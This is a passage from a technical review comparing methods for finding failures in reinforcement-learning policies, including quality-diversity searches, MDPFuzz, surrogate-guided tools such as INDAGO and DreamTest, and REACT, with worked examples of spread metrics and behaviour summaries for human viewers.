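| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
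| Lunar Lander | +206% | +152% | about equal |
| Taxi | +12% | −23% | −27% |

Only MAP-Elites beat random testing in all three tasks. Novelty search did very well in two, but its results in Lunar Lander varied widely between repetitions. MAP-Elites also found more faults than MDPFuzz every time, although Mazouni and colleagues had expected a search for variety to find only a competitive number.

The evidence that these methods find more kinds of fault is weaker. Mazouni and colleagues counted the boxes that contained at least one faulty run. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites filled 189% more of these boxes than random testing, and novelty search filled 138% more, so variety grew almost as much as the number of faults. There was no significant difference in Bipedal Walker or Taxi, so the additional faults in Bipedal Walker must have fallen mostly into boxes that random testing would also have filled.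 The count also favours MAP-Elites, because MAP-Elites tries to fill the same grid that is used to measure the results.

In Lunar Lander, the final states of the failures found by the quality-diversity methods were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing, even though the landings were more varied. Mazouni and colleagues think that the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. Whether these count as one kind of failure or many depends on whether we are studying what the policy hits or how it lands. In Taxi, MDPFuzz found the fewest faults, but their final states were the most widely spread, by up to 50%. Its freshness rule may therefore increase variety in some tasks, but this comparison did not include the version without the rule.

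### How much the descriptor matters

Mazouni and colleagues repeated the Bipedal Walker test with four pairs of descriptors. They had started with the robot's distance from the goal and the angle of its body. The alternatives used measures such as the force at the joints, jumping, and the angle and speed of the hips.

With the least suitable pair, the advantage of MAP-Elites over random testing fell from 30% to 11.5%. Novelty search was far more sensitive to the choice of pair, finding 90% more faults than random testing with one pair and about 20% fewer with another. This makes sense because MAP-Elites also uses the return to guide its search, while novelty search uses only the descriptor. If a descriptor captures differences unrelated to failure, novelty search will use its tests to explore them.

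The choice of descriptor made little difference to how the methods compared on kinds of fault. MDPFuzz was about 10% behind on average. A tester can't know in advance which descriptor will work best. All four pairs of measures were sensible and designed by hand, so the results don't show how MAP-Elites would perform with a poor descriptor.

### Predicting failures before running them

MDPFuzz and the quality-diversity methods run the policy from every candidate start. If a run takes a minute, 5,000 tests take more than three days. One alternative is to train a surrogate, a model that predicts from the start alone whether the policy will fail, and to simulate only the starts where it predicts failure is most likely. INDAGO, which Biagiola and Tonella published in 2024, trains a neural network as the surrogate, using starts and outcomes recorded during the policy's own training. It then searches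 for starts with the highest predicted probability of failure.

In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) added variety as a second objective. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, selects starts one at a time, each time evolving 50 candidates to raise both their predicted chance of failure and their difference from the starts already selected. This produces a set of candidates in which none is better than another on both objectives. The tool then selects either the candidate with the highest predicted chance of failure or the one with the best trade-off. The simulator runs the selected starts after all the selections have been made.

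They compared INDAGO-Nexus, the trade-off version, with INDAGO on three policies, using 50 repetitions of each. To count kinds of failure, they grouped the failed runs by the path of the vehicle or the height of the robot over time. In a parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 10 failures of 7 kinds, while INDAGO found 14.5 failures of 5 kinds. In a driving task, INDAGO-Nexus found 5.5 kinds and INDAGO found 3, although the number varied greatly between repetitions. For a humanoid robot, both methods found a median of one kind.

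The driving task also shows that finding more failures can add few new kinds. In one configuration, taking the best trade-off gave 30 failures of 5 kinds, while taking the start most likely to fail gave 50 failures of 6 kinds. In parking, the trade-off gave both more failures and more kinds, with 10 failures of 7 kinds compared with 7 failures of 3 or 4 kinds.

Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus found its first failure 67% sooner than INDAGO in the driving task. They ran a few of the driving configurations on a considerably faster computer, so the hardware may explain part of this gap.

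### Old failures and new ones

Surrogates that learn from training records may learn outdated outcomes, because the policy keeps changing during training. The final policy may succeed from a start where an early version failed. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran recorded starts with the final policies. In parking, about 60% of the recorded failures became successes, and the overall failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. Some recorded successes also became failures. Earlier evaluations of these surrogates had treated the old outcomes as correct.

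INDAGO's searches begin from recorded failures and may return them almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues therefore count a failure only if its start does not match that of any recorded failure to four decimal places. This rules out exact copies, but a start that differs by 0.001 in one coordinate still counts as new.

Their surrogate, DreamTest, is a world model, a network trained to predict what happens next in an environment, so it predicts how a run will unfold rather than only its outcome. From a candidate start, it predicts the agent's action, the next state, the chance that the run ends there and the chance that such an ending is a failure, then repeats this for the next step. To get the failure score, DreamTest multiplies the probability that the run ends at each step by the predicted chance of failure if it does, and adds up the results. If an imagined run has a 50% chance of ending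 at step 10 with a failure chance of 0.2, and otherwise ends at step 20 with a failure chance of 0.8, its score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. DreamTest averages this score over several imagined runs.

These predictions separated failures from successes better than those of five earlier surrogates. On outcomes from the final policies, the AUROC was 0.82 in parking (compared with 0.71 for the best earlier surrogate in that task), 0.80 for a humanoid (compared with 0.76) and 0.83 in driving (compared with 0.73).

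For the search, each method could propose 50 starts to run in the simulator. The table gives the average number of new failures among them for the best combination of surrogate and search method. Every surrogate here is an average of ten separately trained models:

| Task | DreamTest | Best other surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 |

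The difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. In parking, random testing found 0.5 failures in 50 runs, and MDPFuzz did no better with the same small budget. INDAGO-Nexus found 5.7, and the best search with a single DreamTest model found 10.2.

For the humanoid and in driving, DreamTest did best when it used its predictions to rank 3,000 randomly generated starts and proposed the highest-scoring ones, without evolutionary search. In driving, this found 12.2 new failures, while a genetic search that began from recorded failures found 3.8 because it used much of its budget on failures that were already known. In parking, where failures are rarest, ranking found only 6.6, while a search that improved recorded failures step by step found 14.5.

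Xu and colleagues also grouped the new failures by how the runs unfolded and counted how many groups each method's failures covered. They repeated the count with every number of groups from 2 to 40, which avoids choosing a number that happens to favour one method. DreamTest's failures covered the most groups in almost every case. However, a method that finds more failures will usually cover more groups even if it does nothing to seek variety.

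Neither DreamTest nor INDAGO-Nexus uses the policy's action probabilities. DreamTest predicts the agent's actions, but it learns them from the training record, which includes actions by earlier versions of the policy. It may therefore predict mistakes that the final policy no longer makes, so every predicted failure still needs to be checked by running that policy.

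## What the search should look for: low certainty, difference or failure

Searches of a fixed policy can look for hesitant runs, unusual runs or failed runs. A small pool of runs shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a greedy agent in the flat grid has produced these seven, and a developer has time to watch three:

| Run | What happens | Return | Average action probability |
|---|---|---|---|
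| A | Goes straight to the target | 42 | 0.95 |
| B | Crosses diagonally, with two good moves nearly tied | 34 | 0.55 |
| C | Same as B, from a neighbouring cell | 36 | 0.57 |
| D | Stalls in the top corner | −100 | 0.90 |
| E | Same as D, from a neighbouring cell | −100 | 0.91 |
| F | Moves back and forth between two cells | −100 | 0.60 |
| G | Reaches the target after a long detour | 10 | 0.80 |

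A search for low certainty picks B, C and F, two of which are flawless. A search for low returns picks D, E and F, so the developer watches the same stall twice. A search for difference avoids picking both D and E, but it may miss a failure whose path resembles a success.

Altmann and colleagues compared several search targets in their 2025 preprint. They judged the results by fidelity, a score for how widely the returns in a set of trajectories are spread. Elsewhere in explainable AI, fidelity usually means how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does.

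### REACT against a direct search for fidelity

If a wide spread of returns is the aim, the obvious method is to use fidelity itself as the fitness. In both gridworlds, this did worse than choosing starts at random:

| Task | REACT | Random starts | Direct search for fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlatGrid11 | 0.744 | 0.355 | 0.255 |
| HoleyGrid | 2.130 | 1.486 | 0.291 |

REACT's fidelity was 110% higher than that of random starts in the flat grid and 43% higher in the grid with holes. These gains are substantial but well below the "up to 400%" that Altmann and colleagues reported in 2024. One objection to the comparison is that the search tries many more starts than the random baseline.

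That objection does not apply to the comparison with the direct search if both searches used the same population and number of generations. Evidently, a large number of runs did not guarantee a wide spread of returns.

In FetchReach, the robot-arm task, Altmann and colleagues tested policies after 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 training steps. REACT had the highest fidelity only for the 50,000-step policy. This may be because a better policy's returns vary less. Each step away from the target loses the agent a point, so if it nearly always arrives within five steps, its returns will nearly always differ by at most five points. Much of that difference will reflect how far away the target was. REACT's fitness still favours varied paths, but those paths may no longer produce very different returns.

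In 2024, Altmann and colleagues found that returns from unusual starts became more varied with longer training. The three stages in the 2025 comparison also do not test whether much longer training causes overfitting, because the longest was close to 100,000 steps, the shortest training in the 2024 comparison.

### How a search for spread can reduce it

The direct search could also have found the set of runs that REACT found in the flat grid, so the best possible set has a fidelity of at least 0.744. The direct search scored 0.255, which is evidence of a poor search and doesn't show that looking for spread is a bad idea.

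One likely difficulty is that spread is a property of a set of runs, while an evolutionary search selects individual runs. If the direct search never rescores the runs it keeps, as in REACT's 2024 pseudocode, it can discard the run that makes the set varied.

Suppose the search keeps two runs and measures spread by the standard deviation of the returns. The first run succeeds with a return of 42 and scores 0, because there is nothing to compare it with. The second run fails with a return of −100 and scores 71, the standard deviation of the two returns. The third run fails in the same way, also with a return of −100, and scores 67, the standard deviation of all three returns. The search then keeps the two runs with the highest scores, which are both failures, and the spread of the kept set falls from 71 to 0.

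Replacing a run only if the replacement raises the fidelity of the whole set ensures that the search never ends with a lower-fidelity set than it started with. This rule is better than rescoring every run with the fidelity of the whole set, which would not solve the problem because all the runs would have the same score and there would be no basis for selecting one over another.

Once a developer has the greedy run from each of the flat grid's 80 starts, they can find the ten returns with the largest standard deviation by checking only eleven sets. These ten always consist of some number of the lowest returns and the rest from the highest, because moving any single return towards one of the two extremes increases the spread. The sets therefore range from ten high returns and no low ones to ten low returns and no high ones. The best of them gives the greatest spread that any search could reach,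 which would be a more informative comparison for REACT than a direct search that performs worse than chance.

### What a wide spread of returns rewards

The standard deviation also helps to show what a measure of spread favours. Take a set of ten runs from the flat grid, where a typical success has a return of 42 and a stall has a return of −100:

| Returns in the set | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
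| Ten at 42 | 0 |
| Ten spread evenly between 34 and 49 | 5 |
| Nine at 42 and one at −100 | 43 |
| Five at 42 and five at −100 | 71 |
| One at 42 and nine at −100 | 43 |
| Ten at −100 | 0 |

A single failure adds far more spread than any variety among the successes, so a search that finds routes of every length can score much lower than one that returns nine copies of the same route and one stall. Nine successes and one failure also get the same score as one success and nine failures, although a developer would draw very different conclusions from the two sets.

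The bottom row is the most troubling for anyone looking for weaknesses, because ten runs that stall in ten different places would have no spread in their returns. In the pool of seven runs, the three returns with the largest standard deviation are 42, −100 and −100. A, D and E, which show one stall twice, therefore get the same score as A, D and F, which show two kinds of failure.

The choice of measure matters too. The interquartile range of the returns, which is the length of the box in a box plot, is zero for nine successes with a return of 42 and one failure, so finding the failure does not increase it.

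Spread also depends on how the developer set up the rewards. If a run in the flat grid could last 200 steps instead of 100, each stall would have a return of −200. The standard deviation of the returns from nine successes and one stall would rise from 43 to 73, even though the only change in the policy's behaviour would be standing still for longer.

Spread can be compared between tasks by dividing the standard deviation of the returns by the difference between the best and worst possible returns, which gives a value between 0 and 0.5. Dividing by the average return is common for positive quantities, but it works poorly when returns can be negative, because the average can then be near or below zero. With nine successes and one stall, this ratio is 43/27.8, or about 1.5. With seven successes and three stalls, the average return is −0.6 and the ratio is about −108.

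Anyone who implements a spread score can test it on identical runs. Ten runs with a return of 34 should score zero, and so should ten with a return of −100. The second check matters because some mistakes appear only when returns are negative. For example, a program that compares each return with the absolute value of the average would correctly find no difference among the runs at 34. For the runs at −100, it would compare −100 with 100 and record a difference of 200 each time, so ten identical failures would appear to vary widely. FetchReach would expose this mistake because its returns are never above zero.

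Fidelity can exceed 1, as the HoleyGrid scores show, so a value of 0.744 does not show how close REACT came to the greatest possible spread. Scores also cannot be compared across tasks. Random starts in HoleyGrid had twice the fidelity of REACT's runs in the flat grid, probably because the tasks offer different returns. This is not evidence that random search works better in HoleyGrid.

### Which part of REACT's fitness does the work

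Altmann and colleagues also ran searches that used only one part of REACT's fitness: certainty, local diversity or global diversity. On the gridworlds, certainty alone and local diversity alone gave a fidelity near zero. Global diversity alone did about as well as the full fitness, or better, in two settings.

The result for certainty seems to count against searching for hesitant runs, but its meaning depends on what the search was trying to do. There are at least three possibilities:

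- If the search raised certainty, it would collect runs in which the policy was sure of itself. Many of these would probably be successes along familiar routes. A fidelity near zero would then be unsurprising, and it would provide no evidence about low certainty.
- If the search lowered certainty, a fidelity near zero would mean that the least certain runs had similar returns. They could all be successes like B and C, in which case low certainty would be a poor guide to failure in these grids.
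- If the search rewarded runs whose certainty differed from that of the others, as the full fitness does, the result would mean that different levels of certainty did not lead to different returns.

Even in the second case, fidelity is the wrong measure of whether low certainty reveals weakness. Ten low-certainty failures with a return of −100 have no more spread than ten low-certainty successes with a return of 42, so a search that detected failures perfectly could also score zero. Counting the failures in each set would answer the question directly. Reporting each set's average certainty would also help, by confirming whether the search had moved towards low or high certainty.

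The result for local diversity is also ambiguous. In the flat grid, successful runs that cover different numbers of cells have different returns, so a set with evenly spread local diversity should have some spread in its returns. But that spread is small compared with the effect of one failure. The search may have found runs of very different lengths and still scored low because it found no stalls. Or it may have maximised the number of cells covered, which would produce ten long runs with similar returns.

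Global diversity performed strongly, and it is easier to use than certainty because it needs no action probabilities. This avoids the problems of scoring certainty for Q-learning agents and continuous actions. A developer who wants varied runs could reasonably start with global diversity and add certainty only if it reveals something that the agent's paths do not.

However, this ranking of the components relies on fidelity. Certainty could contribute something that does not show up in the spread of returns. Two successful runs along different routes may have the same return, even if one passes through a state where the policy is close to making a serious mistake. A developer who can see the action probabilities in that state learns something useful that fidelity does not measure.

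### Which runs help people judge an agent

Altmann and colleagues wanted to help people understand policies, but a spread of returns is only a proxy for understanding, which is hard to measure directly. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) point out that studies with people are expensive and that researchers have no agreed definition of an interpretable policy, so whether one policy is easier to interpret than another depends on the definition chosen.

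Showing selected behaviour is only one way to explain a policy. Saulières distinguishes four approaches: summarising what the policy does, putting it into a readable form such as a decision tree, describing the task in terms that people understand, and providing tools for visual analysis. Viewers need no technical knowledge to follow a summary, but someone has to decide what it shows.

The 2018 studies of HIGHLIGHTS and of critical states supported showing people moments where the choice of action matters. Sequeira and Gervasio observe that HIGHLIGHTS tends to show an agent at its best, and they wanted to know whether people could also identify what an agent was bad at.

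A 2020 study used several agents designed for a video game based on Frogger, with different goals and different abilities to perceive the game. After training, each agent had its own strengths and weaknesses. In an online experiment, participants watched summaries of each agent's behaviour, made using different rules for choosing clips. Some rules chose states that the agent visited often or rarely, some used the certainty of its actions, and others used the value of a state or the sequence of steps towards a goal. The participants then judged the agent's abilities and limitations.

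The best rule depended on the kind of agent. Summaries of only good moments, or only bad ones, could mislead people about an agent's performance. Combining frequently and infrequently visited states gave an accurate idea of its general ability. Short sequences of an agent overcoming a difficulty and reaching its goal gave an accurate picture of its strategy.

These findings are a reason for caution when using a failure search to choose which runs people see. A developer repairing a policy may want only failures, but someone deciding whether to rely on it also needs to see what it usually does. When choosing their population size, Altmann and colleagues wrote that they also wanted a few runs whose behaviour was not outstanding. Their fitness function does not ensure this, because an ordinary run is likely to resemble other runs and therefore score poorly. The simplest remedy is to add a run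 from the training start and one or two from random starts.

The results support variety in general, but the study did not test REACT. Participants watched clips rather than whole runs, and the variety came from using several rules to choose states. An evolutionary search for different paths could produce a less helpful kind of variety.

### Choosing runs with the viewer in mind

Another approach chooses examples by what a viewer is likely to infer from them. Huang and colleagues (2017), whose work Sequeira and Gervasio describe, wanted to help people work out a robot's goal. They modelled how a person infers the reward that the robot is trying to maximise from its behaviour, and selected the examples that best distinguished the true reward from the alternatives.

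The most informative run need not be uncertain, unusual or unsuccessful. For example, one agent might take the shortest route while another avoids walking beside walls. From many starts the two behave identically, so watching those runs cannot reveal which agent it is. A single run is enough to tell them apart if the shortest route from its start follows a wall.

Lage and colleagues (2019) compared this model of the viewer with a simpler one, in which a person expects an agent to act in a new state as it did in similar states. In their experiments, the better model depended on the task. According to Altmann and colleagues, summaries based on the simpler model were more helpful when people did not know the task well.

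Based on the simpler model, an evaluator can test a set of runs without participants. For each start the set leaves out, the evaluator predicts that the policy will behave as it does from the most similar start in the set, then runs the policy to check. This test would show whether Altmann and colleagues are right to assume, in their discussion of HoleyGrid, that states not covered by REACT's runs would lead to comparable behaviour.

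This result is easy to misread, because seeing the policy's failures can make a viewer's predictions less accurate. Suppose the policy fails from four of the 80 starts in the flat grid, and a set of ten runs contains all four failures. If each run in the set is the closest match for seven of the remaining 70 starts, the viewer will predict failure for 28 of them. The policy succeeds from all 70, so only 60% of the predictions are correct. A viewer shown ten ordinary successes would predict success everywhere and be correct for 66 of the remaining 70 starts, or 94%, without learning that the policy ever fails.

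Neither set shows a viewer both what the failures look like and how often they occur. A developer can measure the failure rate separately on random starts and show it next to the videos. In an experiment with people, it would make sense to score predictions about successful and failed runs separately, because a participant who always predicts success would otherwise appear to understand the policy very well.

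### What each method costs and what it misses

Random starts are a sensible first step for most purposes, because only an unselected sample gives a direct estimate of how common failures are. If a policy fails from 1% of starts, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who sees none therefore has good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, at least for starts drawn in the same way. The developer can also choose varied examples from the same runs.

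Guided searches become more useful when even rare failures are unacceptable, or when each run uses a lot of resources. How well they work then depends largely on the predictor that guides them. In *Surrogate Reloaded*, Braszczyński (2025) tested convolutional neural networks as predictors of failure. A genetic search found an average of 25.76 failures when guided by one of these networks, compared with 14.98 when guided by the baseline predictor. This is a 72% increase in the number of failures, but the number of different kinds of failure may have increased by more or less than that.

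All the methods below except HIGHLIGHTS need a simulator that can start a run from a chosen state. The resource figures come from the experiments described earlier, so they indicate scale rather than minimum requirements.

| Method | What else it needs | What it finds | What it can miss | Cost in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | A fault test, to count failures | How common failures are | Rare failures | 300 to detect a 1% failure rate with 95% probability |
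| Search for low certainty | Action probabilities | Ties and hesitant errors | Confident errors | At least one for each start tried |
| REACT | Action probabilities | Runs with different paths, coverage and certainty | Failures that look like successes | About 530 in a gridworld; about 38,000 in FetchReach |
| Global diversity alone | Positions visited | Different routes | Hesitation, timing and changes other than position | Similar to REACT with the same settings |
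| Direct search for fidelity | Reward | Widely spread returns, if the selection rule works | Different behaviour with the same return | Similar to REACT with the same settings |
| STARLA | Action probabilities, reward, a fault test and recorded episodes | Many faulty episodes | Whether the faults are of different kinds | 4,448 to 6,941, including the starting episodes |
| MDPFuzz | Reward and a fault test | Crashes near starts where small changes matter | Failures far from those starts | 5,000 in the tests with a fixed budget |
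| MAP-Elites | Reward, a behaviour descriptor and a fault test | The lowest-return run of each kind | Differences that the descriptor leaves out | 5,000 |
| Novelty search | A behaviour descriptor and a fault test | Unusual runs, some of them failures | Failures that resemble known runs | 5,000 |
| DreamTest | Training records and a fault test | Failures that a model can predict from past experience | Failures unlike those in the records | 50 after training the model |
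| HIGHLIGHTS | Estimated values of actions | Moments where the choice matters | How the agent got there and how the run ended | Ordinary runs of the agent |
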